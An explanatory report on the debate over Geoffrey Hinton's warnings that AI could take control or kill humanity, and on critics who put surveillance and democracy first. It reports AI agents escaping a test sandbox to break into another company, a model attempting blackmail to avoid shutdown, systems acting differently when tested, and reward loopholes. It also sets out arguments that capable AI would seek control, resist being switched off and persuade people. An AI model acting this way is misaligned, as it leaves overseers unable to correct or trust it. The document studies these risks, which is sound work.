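# Is AI a Threat to Human Survival or to Freedom and Democracy? Geoffrey Hinton's Warning and Its Critics

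## What are the two views, and where do they differ?

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on artificial neural networks, the programs that learn from examples and underlie nearly all current AI. Since leaving Google in 2023, he has warned that AI systems may become more capable than people, take control from them and perhaps kill them all. Many other scientists and several heads of AI companies share the warning. Their critics think the danger to act on is how governments, companies and political campaigns already use AI to watch people, persuade them and make decisions about them.

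The existential view is that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control, and that preventing this deserves priority. The freedoms-and-democracy view is that the first priority should be preventing people and organisations from using AI in ways that harm civil liberties and democratic institutions. Both views involve priorities as well as facts, so two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do first.

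### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. An AI-designed virus that killed everyone would be an example of the first. If AI systems came to run the power grids, banks and armies, and people could never take back control, eight billion people might still be alive but have no say in what happened to them. This second outcome is called permanent disempowerment. It would usually result from loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems that act against their wishes.

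Writers on both sides blur these terms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical study of the debate, gives examples from each. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and doubts the warnings, does much the same with "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". The study proposes keeping "existential risk" mainly for extinction, which would be tidier but would leave out much of what people in this dispute fear. Hinton's own estimates refer to different outcomes. In an interview that Fortune covered, he gave his often-quoted "wild guess" of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI systems take over. In September 2026, according to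 Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026), he called a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone not unreasonable.

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It could, for example, outdo the best chemists at chemistry and the best generals at strategy. Hinton defines it more briefly as "smarter than people". Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* reports that he gave the *Guardian* this definition in October 2026 because President Trump had started using the word for AI in general. Hinton pointed out that calling a system smarter than people doesn't make it so.

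Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Suppose a company tells a system to raise its customer-satisfaction scores, and the system sends the survey only to happy customers. That follows the instruction but isn't what the company intended. People can catch that trick, but the worry about superintelligence is that they could not catch the tricks of a system cleverer than they are. A second difficulty, which Hinton raised at a conference in Toronto in June 2024, is that people do not all intend the same things. He said that some people think it good to drop heavy bombs on children and some don't, and "you can't align with both of them". Deschamps reported the remark in *Surveillance risks posed by AI among the technology’s most urgent problems*.

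An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line. For example, a user can have an agent compare holiday flights, fill in the forms and pay. People in this debate cite a case from summer 2026, when hundreds of agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped their confinement and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

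Civil liberties are individual protections against power, such as privacy, free expression, free assembly and due process. A government that can use face recognition to list everyone who attended a demonstration has weakened privacy and free assembly, even if it never arrests anybody. Democratic institutions are elections, legislatures, courts, a free press and other means by which people choose and check their government. A forged video of a candidate, released the night before a vote, interferes with an election. An agency that cuts off a family's benefits based on a score that no judge can examine has avoided court review.

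### How the argument became public

Hinton, then 75, left Google in spring 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely. Ten years earlier, the company had bought a neural-network business he founded with two students. According to TRT World, he told an MIT conference that machines able to outsmart people threatened humanity's survival, and admitted that until very recently he had thought the problem was a long way off. Bengio, who had just joined a call for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, broadly agreed with him, but said his main concern was people exploiting AI to destabilise democracies, spread disinformation and mount cyberattacks.

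Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team until the company forced her out, immediately objected that Hinton was skipping over discrimination, hate language and nonconsensual pornography "to worry about something farther off". She also faulted him for keeping quiet while he had a position of power at Google, especially after the company's 2020 break with Timnit Gebru, a researcher who had studied the harms of large language models. Complaints like hers grew into the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of AI extinction draws attention or resources away from present harms.

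On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton and Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the people who wrote the standard textbook on AI; the leaders of Meta did not sign. The sentence gives no mechanism, date, probability or remedy, which made it easy for people with quite different reasons to sign. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that an accompanying preamble acknowledged a broad range of urgent AI risks and explained that the most severe ones were hard to raise in public.

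An editorial in the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how the public discusses risk, asks why people shouldn't care about both, and about the connections between them. It grants that time and money are finite and that somebody has to set priorities, but complains that the editorial and others like it ignore what an existential risk would imply for those priorities.

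The argument intensified again on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and explained why on X. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within minutes. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right, that he himself put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

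Both men qualified their warnings, though retellings often left this out. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low, but fears a superintelligence that emerges once AI systems improve themselves. In a television interview covered by IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon said there is "no risk of extinction" right now. He raised the idea of a temporary ban on making models more capable, and was hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down.

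Reactions followed the existing divide. Hinton went on the BBC's *Newsnight* the next day and called Hubinger's figure not unreasonable. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, was shocked but suspected that some of the messaging could be marketing by two companies preparing to sell shares to the public, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. The science writer Philip Ball went further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argued that the industry had imposed the extinction story on everyone else, and that people should contest that framing rather than the percentages.

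### Each view at its strongest

People who hold the existential view argue that several companies are trying to build systems that would outthink people, and that no one, including the companies' own alignment researchers, knows how to make such a system keep to what people want. Competition pushes each company to continue anyway. If the attempt goes wrong, the system may be able to resist correction, so people could not rely on the usual way of making a technology safe, which is to let it fail and then fix it. As Hinton puts it, "you don't get a second chance". A sensible person would not board a bus that had a ten percent chance of crashing, and an AI disaster would endanger everyone alive. They conclude that prevention has to start before the danger is visible and take priority over problems that people can still fix later.

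The freedoms-and-democracy view focuses on harms from AI that already exists. Identifiable governments and companies are using it to track people, flood them with persuasive falsehoods and judge them by methods they cannot see or contest, which concentrates power in few hands. The harm compounds because a society relies on a free press, honest elections and independent courts to notice and correct its mistakes, including those about AI, so losing them makes every other danger worse. Legislatures already know how to write laws for the people responsible. In this view, blaming the machine excuses those people and makes the companies that built it look like the only ones competent to handle it.

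### Five questions

The two dangers are usually labeled "near-term" and "long-term", which is confusing because the labels combine several measures. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), a paper on priorities in AI ethics, lists them: when a problem arises, what level of technology it involves, how well people understand it, how high the stakes are, and how long the consequences last. A problem can be near-term by one measure and long-term by another. It is clearer to divide the disagreement into five questions: how bad the harm is, how likely it is, how soon it would happen, who causes it, and what counts as evidence.

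The two views seem to differ most on how bad the harm would be. Extinction is total and final, while a rigged election or a wrongful arrest leaves people alive to seek redress. The difference is smaller if AI could keep a dictatorship in power indefinitely, because that harm would also be close to final.

No one has ever observed an AI takeover, so every estimate of its probability is a judgement, and the estimates vary widely. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports Hinton's estimate of 10 percent, the 10 to 25 percent that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives for a catastrophe to civilisation, and the near-certainty of Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AI surveillance, by contrast, is already happening, and people dispute its extent and effects, such as how many votes a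 forgery changes or how much a camera deters a protester.

The two views differ on timing. The freedoms-and-democracy view is about present harms, while the existential view is about a future threat whose expected date its holders keep moving closer. Hinton told the BBC that he once expected machines to overtake people in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or fewer. If he is right, "long-term" no longer describes his worry well. If machines take several decades longer than he expects, there may be time to deal with surveillance before superintelligence.

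The two views also differ over who the culprit is. The existential view's central case is a machine that acts against everyone's wishes, including its makers', while the rival view's is an owner who does harm with a machine that works as intended. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science that some thirty governments and international bodies helped to guide, similarly distinguish malicious use from malfunctions, which include loss of control. They add a third category, systemic risks, for harms such as job losses and the erosion of human autonomy. Some cases combine features of both views. If a terrorist group used AI to design a pandemic virus, the culprit would be human but the result could be existential. The culprit in the break-in at Hugging Face is disputed. According to Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo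 de esta tecnología* (2026), some technologists see the break-in as a preview of machines escaping control, and others accuse them of reading human traits into software that only follows instructions.

The last question, about evidence, may be the hardest to settle, because people's answers to the other four depend on it. Human extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to study it, so it has no track record. Those who fear it rely on argument, laboratory experiments, near misses and the opinions of specialists. Many critics want documented harm to actual people, as they would for any other hazard. Bengio and colleagues say governments therefore face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data may leave citizens exposed. They are writing about AI risks in general, but a parliament faces much the same dilemma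 when it must decide about forged videos before it knows whether they change votes.

### Holding both views, and being "moderate"

Because these are separate questions, a person can worry about both dangers, as Hinton does. In his Nobel *Banquet speech*, Hinton (2024) named divisive echo chambers and mass surveillance by authoritarian governments, which he said needed "urgent and forceful attention", before he turned to the "longer term existential threat". Earlier that year, in Toronto, he had said that the existential threat was the one he talked about most but "not the most urgent part". He was more immediately worried about surveillance, since it could keep authoritarian regimes in power where even a supreme court might not restrain them. In the press release for the extinction statement, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also spoke of grappling with misinformation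 and malicious use. The camps also work together. Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of the existential warnings, both served as senior advisers to the international report.

Someone can also believe there is a real chance of extinction and still put civil liberties first, reasoning that people know what to do about face recognition but not yet about superintelligence. Someone else might think extinction very unlikely and still put preventing it first because of what is at stake.

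This also makes "moderate" ambiguous. It may mean assigning a lower probability to disaster. Hinton says he is no doomer, and he isn't one compared with Yudkowsky, whose book on superintelligence is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, considers Hinton's estimates unscientific and harmful. "Moderate" may also mean expecting a slower timetable, as with Gomez, who said in 2024 that he did not expect AI to exceed human abilities any time soon. Or it may mean fearing a different danger, but then the word is misleading, because Mitchell's and Ball's charges aren't mild.

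Hinton can sound moderate and alarmed in the same interview. In *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), an October 2026 interview for *El País*, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 1 percent, but also warned that a Trump victory in the midterm elections would end American democracy. The 1 percent figure is hard to reconcile with what he had told the BBC six weeks earlier.

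## What does Geoffrey Hinton claim, and why?

Hinton makes his case in pieces, in talks and interviews where the questions move him from one danger to the next. Put together, his argument that AI could take control has four premises:

1. Identical copies of a digital neural network can pool what they learn, and brains cannot.
2. Systems with this advantage will probably become more intelligent than people.
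3. A system that pursues goals will form instrumental subgoals, aims that help with almost any other aim, and control is one of them.
4. A system more intelligent than people could persuade them to do what it cannot do itself.

If the premises are true, future AI systems would have a reason to take control and the means to do it. Hinton doesn't conclude that they certainly will, because people could still build systems that don't want to. In NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, a report on his September 2026 BBC interview, he says that building such systems is the problem to work on. So his argument also relies on the claim that nobody yet knows how to build them.

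### How copies pool what they learn

A neural network consists of simulated neurons and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that represents its strength. In the WBUR radio interview *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong*, Hinton explained that programmers write only a short rule for changing the weights. The weights, trillions of them in a large system, come from the data. During training, the computer compares the network's answer with the right one and works out, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. This set of corrections is called the gradient. The computer then adjusts each weight a little and goes on to the next example.

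Because the network is digital, engineers can run a thousand exact copies on different machines and give each copy a different part of the data. Suppose training on its own data would raise a weight by 0.3 in one copy and lower it by 0.1 in another. The machines average the two changes and raise the weight by 0.1 in both copies. They do this for every weight, so the copies stay identical and each learns from text that only the other processed. Hinton says this is why GPT-4 knew so much more than any person.

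People can't share knowledge by copying connection strengths, because no two brains have the same wiring and a strength from one would be useless in another. A teacher has to turn knowledge into sentences, and a student has to work out what to change in their own head. In a July 2025 interview at a United Nations conference, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton said that a sentence carries about 100 bits, while copies of a network with a trillion weights share trillions of bits when they average their gradients. Even at one bit per weight, a single exchange would carry as much information as ten billion sentences.

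The ratio exaggerates the advantage, since bits aren't the same as knowledge and a gradient contains a lot of repetition. Hinton also overstated the advantage by telling Ben Lazarus of the *Spectator* in 2023 that when one agent learns something, "all the others know it instantly". That is roughly true of copies that train together, but not normally of the chatbot copies that answer the public, because their weights stay fixed while they talk. Still, people have no equivalent even of the sharing between copies that train together.

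For most of his career, Hinton assumed that making neural networks more like brains would make them better. He changed his mind in his last years at Google, while trying to run language models on analogue hardware, which might need 30 watts, about as much as a brain, while digital machines need megawatts. The problem, according to CTV News (2024), was that analogue machines that started from the same model diverged as they learned, each finding its own way to do the task, until they could share knowledge only through something like a conversation. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he recalls realising in early 2023 that digital computation has something "the brain can never have". ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, but he says it was this comparison of hardware that frightened him.

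### From knowing more to being more intelligent

Pooling explains how a machine could know more than any person, but it doesn't by itself show that the machine could plan or reason better. For that, Hinton relies on a further belief, that a machine could do anything the human mind does. When the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked him in 2024 whether brains could do anything that machines could not replicate, he answered "No", and he agreed that machines would eventually surpass people. A year later he doubted that even creativity would remain a human advantage.

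When people point out what current systems do badly, Hinton answers that the systems keep getting better at it. Thompson asked him about an experiment by researchers at Apple, in which AI models built for reasoning broke down on the hardest puzzles. Hinton replied that people also give up when a problem is far too hard for them, and nobody concludes that they can't reason at all. That is a fair reply to the claim that the models don't reason, but it doesn't establish that they will keep improving until they surpass us, so the word "probably" belongs in the premise.

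Hinton is also unsure when superintelligence will arrive. In the 2025 interview he said his "big fear" was that it would come in 2029, because the futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted that year long ago and it would be annoying if Kurzweil turned out to be exactly right.

### Why control helps with almost any goal

The third premise is older than Hinton's warnings. In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a sufficiently advanced system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself, gather resources and resist changes to its goal, unless its designers took care to prevent this. His example was a robot that plays chess. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, so if it could plan well enough, it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nothing in the rules of chess is about survival.

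The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Ball cites as proof that the recent warnings are nothing new. Bostrom called it instrumental convergence because systems with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones. A system that makes paper clips and one that looks for cancer drugs would both do better with more money, more computers and nobody able to turn them off.

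Hinton argues that an AI agent is useless unless it can form subgoals, such as getting to an airport in order to travel from Switzerland to North America. Gaining power is a subgoal that helps with nearly everything, "other things being equal", and so is staying in operation. Hinton first described the latter as a self-preservation instinct, then corrected himself, saying that the system would have no instinct and would simply work out that it can't finish a task if it doesn't survive. He also believes that AI systems already have subjective experiences, which many scientists reject, but this argument doesn't depend on that belief.

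A system could also take control without malice. At the Toronto conference in June 2024, Hinton described one that tries to give people what they asked for and concludes that it could do so more efficiently if it took "the control away from the people". In another example, a system told to stop climate change wipes out all life on Earth. That system has misunderstood its instructions, and perhaps someone could correct it. But the first system has understood what people asked for, and correcting it would mean taking back the control it has concluded it needs.

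The theory shows that control would be useful, but whether a particular system would seek it depends on the system's goal. A system that only has to book one flight by noon would have little reason to seize power, and one whose goal includes obeying people would fail at that goal if it overruled them. Hinton's qualifier "other things being equal" allows for both cases. The novelist Stephen Marche, who interviewed him on stage in Toronto, objected that treating control as the best route to an outcome is "a very human understanding". Hinton's favourite counterexample is a test in which a language model tried to blackmail the engineer who was going to turn it off.

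### Why talking might be enough

Hinton's fourth premise is his answer to the many people who are unconvinced because they think they could always switch the AI off. A more intelligent system could talk a person out of doing so, perhaps by insisting that the alarm is false or that a rival will win if the machine stops. On the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026, Hinton said that an AI system could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people", without acting in the physical world. He added that it could design biological and computer viruses, carry out cyberattacks, and get rid of us in "countless other ways".

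People who see AI as a threat to freedom and democracy also worry about persuasion. If a system could talk a guard into leaving a door open, a campaign could use it to talk voters into staying at home. Hinton thinks language models are already very good at persuading people, so this part of his argument would matter even if no machine ever sought power for itself.

Hinton argues that a system that had taken control might kill everyone because it might have no further use for people. He told Thompson that digital systems might keep something like us around to run the power stations, but wouldn't need us after that. This is a further step in his argument that the four premises don't explain, since a system could take control without killing everyone.

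### What his numbers refer to

Hinton has used the same range, 10 to 20 percent, for both a loss of control and extinction, so it is important to know which outcome an estimate refers to. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* gives the range for a loss of control.

| Date and place | Outcome | Time span | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024, BBC radio | Human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
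| April 2025, CBS News | AI takes control | None stated | 10–20% |
| July 2025, Digital Watch | AI kills everyone | 20 years | About 20% |
| 9 September 2026, NDTV on *Newsnight* | AI kills everyone | 10 years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |

Hinton didn't come up with all of these figures himself. In July 2025, Thompson proposed a 20 percent chance of "something catastrophic" in 20 years, and Hinton answered "More or less, yes". They then agreed that they meant a 20 percent chance that everybody dies, not that 20 percent of people would certainly die. The figure on *Newsnight* came from Hubinger.

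The 10 percent risk over ten years that Hinton accepted in 2026 implies more danger per year than the 10 to 20 percent over 30 years he gave in 2024, even though the number looks lower. If the danger were the same every year, the 2024 estimate would come to between 0.35 and 0.74 percent a year, and the 2026 figure to about 1.05 percent. Hinton has not made this calculation, and presumably he doesn't think the danger is the same every year, since he expects the systems to become more capable.

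Hinton does not claim to have calculated his estimates. "These numbers are all just gut feelings", he said in 2025, and on *Newsnight* he said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". He reasons that people have never before made beings that might be more intelligent than themselves, so there are no past cases to count. Common Dreams quotes him explaining that the point of giving numbers is "to say this is a serious risk". On that reading, the difference between 10 and 20 percent hardly matters, but a drop from 10 percent to 1 does. On *Newsnight* he had called it "very foolish" to go as low as 1 percent, but he later gave *El País* that figure.

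### His warnings about what people will do

Hinton talks most about AI takeover, but it is only one of many risks he lists. In Toronto in June 2024 he named surveillance that helps authoritarian states stay in power, lethal autonomous weapons, fake videos that corrupt elections, job losses, cybercrime and bioterrorism, and "finally, the existential threat". Deschamps reported that in the same talk he ranked surveillance as more urgent than takeover. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes him saying on a podcast that people misusing AI account for "most of the risks and all of the short-term risks".

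Hinton made a similar point before he became famous for the other warning. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that it was hard to see how anyone could stop "bad actors" from using AI for bad things, as Fortune (2023) reported.

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. When Marche asked what they would be like, Hinton told him to imagine "something creeping up behind you" that is intent on killing you. He also pointed out that the European Union's AI Act, which restricts many civilian uses of AI, including face recognition, exempts military uses.

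When billionaire philanthropists asked Hinton for advice, he suggested they pay for advertisements to prepare viewers for forged election videos. Each advertisement would show a very convincing fake, then tell viewers at the end that it was fake. He compared this to inoculation, since people who have been harmlessly fooled a few times should be harder to fool when it matters. In his 2024 interview with Thompson, he also suggested putting codes on genuine videos so that viewers could check them on a trusted website. However, the advertisements might lead viewers to distrust real videos as well, which would help politicians deny genuine footage of themselves.

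Hinton raises job losses more often than any other risk except AI takeover. In October 2023, the labour market was his biggest immediate worry, according to another report by Fortune (2023). He argues that when machines replaced physical strength in the Industrial Revolution, people moved to work that needed intelligence. If machines now replace ordinary intellectual work, it isn't clear what work will be left for people to move to. He expects call centres, for example, to keep only a few people to supervise AI systems that know more than the staff ever did. Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*, reports his view that the companies can't earn back what they have spent on AI unless it replaces human labour. Hinton thinks this will probably make a few people much richer and most people poorer. He blames capitalism for that outcome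 and has recommended a universal basic income.

Hinton's warnings about jobs and surveillance are less well supported than his argument about takeover. The takeover argument draws partly on his own field, as when he explains why copies of an AI can pool what they learn. On employment, he reminded Thompson that he is "a scientist, not an economist". On surveillance, he mostly asserts that AI will be very good at it and says little about how a regime would use it. He may still be right, but his Nobel Prize isn't evidence for or against these two warnings.

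In November 2026 he discussed both kinds of danger in an interview with the *Guardian*. According to the Thai news site The Thaiger, he predicted that people will find out within ten years, perhaps sooner, whether they can manage the risks of AI. The failure he then described involved a huge gap between rich and poor, mass unemployment and a society torn to pieces, but not human extinction.

### What he would do about it

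Hinton's main proposal for preventing an AI takeover is to make AI systems care about people. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he compared the relationship he wants between AI and people to that between a mother and her child. A mother is far more capable than her baby and protects it anyway. A system that could rewrite its own program might delete the part that makes it protective, but Hinton argues in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* that it wouldn't choose to, just as most mothers wouldn't switch off their maternal instincts even if that made life easier.

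Here Omohundro's point about goals works in people's favor. A system that cares about people has a reason to keep caring, because people would come to harm if it stopped, but a system that cares about something else has the same kind of reason to keep that goal. Developers would therefore have to get the goal right before the system became capable enough to defend it, and no one has demonstrated a way to do that.

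Looking inside the system to check its goals would help, but Hinton thinks this is very hard. He asked Thompson to imagine a network that answers "yes" to a question because 600,000 faint patterns in the data favour yes and 300,000 favour no. The only full explanation of the answer is all of those patterns together. He once tried adjusting the weights of a small network by hand and found it extremely difficult. So he would instil empathy by training a system on data that exhibit it.

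Hinton also accepts that even if the maternal model worked, people would no longer have the final say. He says that people would be the babies, and he expects the heads of technology companies to resist the idea because they assume that humans must stay in charge. In 2025 he went further and said that the most powerful AI systems would have to be benevolent so that they could restrain malevolent ones built by bad actors, "because we won't be able to". Someone would still have to decide what counts as benevolent, and Hinton himself has pointed out that people can't agree even on whether to bomb children.

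Hinton also wants international research institutes that work only on preventing AI takeover. He thinks the United States and China could cooperate on this even while they compete, because neither wants to lose control to a machine. He wants AI companies to spend about a third of their computing power on safety research. Because he doubts they would do so voluntarily, he called on governments in 2024 to run large safety experiments and make the companies pay for them. He has a simpler proposal for engineered viruses, which is to require companies that make custom genetic material to check what they are making. In a Channel 4 News interview covered by Dir.bg's *"Кръстникът на AI": Все още сме нямали AI-Чернобил. Но той ще дойде*, he also supported slowing the race between companies and said AI systems should not build their own successors without strict rules.

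Hinton's proposal closest to ordinary law is a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Companies would have to give this independent authority good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm before releasing it. He cites thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, as the precedent that showed "releasing and then suing" was the wrong approach. He also backs an international plan for formal tests of advanced models, independent assessors and common standards. According to The Thaiger, Finland's president and 32 other countries, including Germany, Canada and Singapore, support the plan.

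A regulator like this could deal with both of the dangers he describes, since its inspectors could test whether a model would help a secret police force and whether it would deceive its makers. But AI is harder to test than drugs. A pill works the same way whether or not it is in a trial, whereas Hinton himself, in the October 2026 interview, mentioned research suggesting that AI systems behave differently when they detect a test, so a good result might show only how a model behaves under testing.

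### How good are his forecasts?

Hinton's best-known forecast was wrong. In 2016 he predicted that within five years AI would be much better than doctors at interpreting medical images. Thompson remembered him saying that radiologists would mostly be out of work by then. Hinton says he meant only reading scans, and never expected AI to take over the rest of radiologists' work, such as advising patients about treatment. But even the narrower prediction failed. In 2024 he thought AI would need another five to ten years, and in 2025 he said he had been wrong "by about a factor of three".

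Hinton has given somewhat different explanations for the error in his radiology forecast. In 2024 he said that medicine is slow to adopt new things and that he had overestimated how fast the technology would improve. In 2025 he mentioned only the medical profession's conservatism, though he called it part of the reason. The 2024 explanation is more useful for judging his other forecasts because in it he admits a mistake about AI itself, on a task that he knew well and that researchers could measure. An error of the same proportion would turn his "ten years" for superintelligence into thirty. It would not show that superintelligence isn't coming, and he still thinks he was right about where radiology is heading.

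Some of his forecasts are too vague to test. In December 2025 he predicted that AI would become able to "replace many other jobs" in 2026 (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better*). He did not say how many jobs, and AI could become able to replace workers without actually replacing them.

His forecast in the November 2026 *Guardian* interview is much easier to check. Khaama Press reports that he warned of a crisis on the scale of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack on the power supply or a failure that disrupts the financial system for a week. The Hungarian site 444 gives the date as this year or next. Hinton compared the summer's break-in at Hugging Face to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a warning that came before Chernobyl. He thinks the world would recover from an AI Chernobyl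 and that it might frighten leaders other than President Trump into acting.

His forecast runs to the end of 2027. He didn't say whether the attack would come from AI agents acting on their own or from people using them, so even if a blackout fulfilled the forecast, both sides could still disagree about who was to blame.

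## Who disagrees with Hinton, and on what grounds?

Hinton's critics make different objections, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the rest. Yann LeCun, the French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks Hinton is wrong about how intelligent machines would behave. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI will change the world over decades, slowly enough for people to stay in charge. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and others who study AI's effects on society complain that Hinton overlooks people AI has already harmed. Several writers on politics and technology think the danger comes from people who use AI against other people.

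### Would an intelligent machine want control?

LeCun used to be Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. According to the French report *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, one of his reasons is that the wish to dominate comes from human evolution and doesn't follow from intelligence. People compete for rank because rank helped their ancestors, and a machine has no such ancestors. His other reason is that companies will never reach human-level intelligence just by making larger language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.

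The point about evolution is an objection to Hinton's third premise, that a system with goals will tend to seek control. The point about language models is an objection to his second, that AI will probably become more intelligent than people.

Hinton can accept LeCun's point about evolution, because his own argument doesn't require AI to want to dominate. Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to resist being switched off even though it didn't care about rank. LeCun has ruled out one motive for seeking control, but not the one Hinton relies on.

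LeCun's better answer is that engineers decide what a system's goals are. In 2023 he proposed giving AI an "objective function", a formula for scoring its possible actions, that would deter it from harmful ones. Bengio doubted this, telling the New Statesman that it is "very difficult to write a reward function that does exactly what you want" and that the system usually finds loopholes. For example, a cleaning robot that loses points for any dirt its camera sees could get a perfect score by covering the camera. LeCun still expects guardrails to work. Nobody can yet test them on a system more intelligent than its designers, so this part of the dispute rests on predictions.

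On 16 September 2026, LeCun told an audience at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, that language models are very limited and not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in a text. LeCun prefers a design called JEPA (Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture), which builds an internal representation of its surroundings and predicts how they will change. If a cup were sliding off a table, such a system would predict the fall without needing words. LeCun thinks machines need this kind of "world model" to understand physical things as babies and animals do.

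Hinton doesn't believe that a system has to act on the world to understand it. He told the New Statesman that such a requirement would be "awfully tough on astrophysicists", who can't act on black holes. Bengio once agreed with LeCun. In a 2017 talk he told his audience to set aside their fears because machines were still far behind a two-year-old, but ChatGPT later changed his mind. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*, an August 2026 column that mostly stresses how little people use AI, says that AI has begun to solve mathematical problems that had puzzled leading minds for years. LeCun could reply that mathematics isn't the physical world, but the description "very limited" is becoming hard to defend.

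Even if LeCun is right about language models, that may only postpone the problem. In 2023 he had "no doubt that superhuman AI systems will eventually exist", and he proposed JEPA as a way to get closer. But he expects machines to reach the intelligence of a rat and then a dog first, which would give people time to correct mistakes. The French report compares this with aviation, where engineers built aeroplanes, saw some of them crash and improved the next ones. That method works only if people can correct the failures, which Hinton doubts.

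LeCun and Hinton also read the summer's break-in at Hugging Face differently. Hinton saw it as a warning like Three Mile Island. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the sandboxes, the closed environments where OpenAI was testing them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable". LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes. But Hinton's argument has never depended on AI disobeying its developers, and a system that breaks into another company while doing exactly what they asked is an example of what he worries about.

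LeCun distrusts the motives of the people who give these warnings. According to the French report, he thinks AI executives spread fear so that governments will restrict open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and leave a few companies with a monopoly. El Destape's *Está delirando* reports that he worries less about extinction than about rules written to protect large companies from newcomers. Yet he also told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both claims could be true if the fear drives away customers but persuades legislators. LeCun also has an interest in the matter, because he heads a newcomer that such rules might hold back.

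His confidence that people can prevent the worst resembles an argument that Torben Swoboda and six colleagues reconstruct in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The argument is that before a superintelligence could kill everyone, people would have to build it, hand over the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it get hold of weapons and then fail to switch it off. They could stop at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker's version is "don't build one". The neuroscientist Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and computer chips, and so would preserve them as people preserve the plants that make oxygen.

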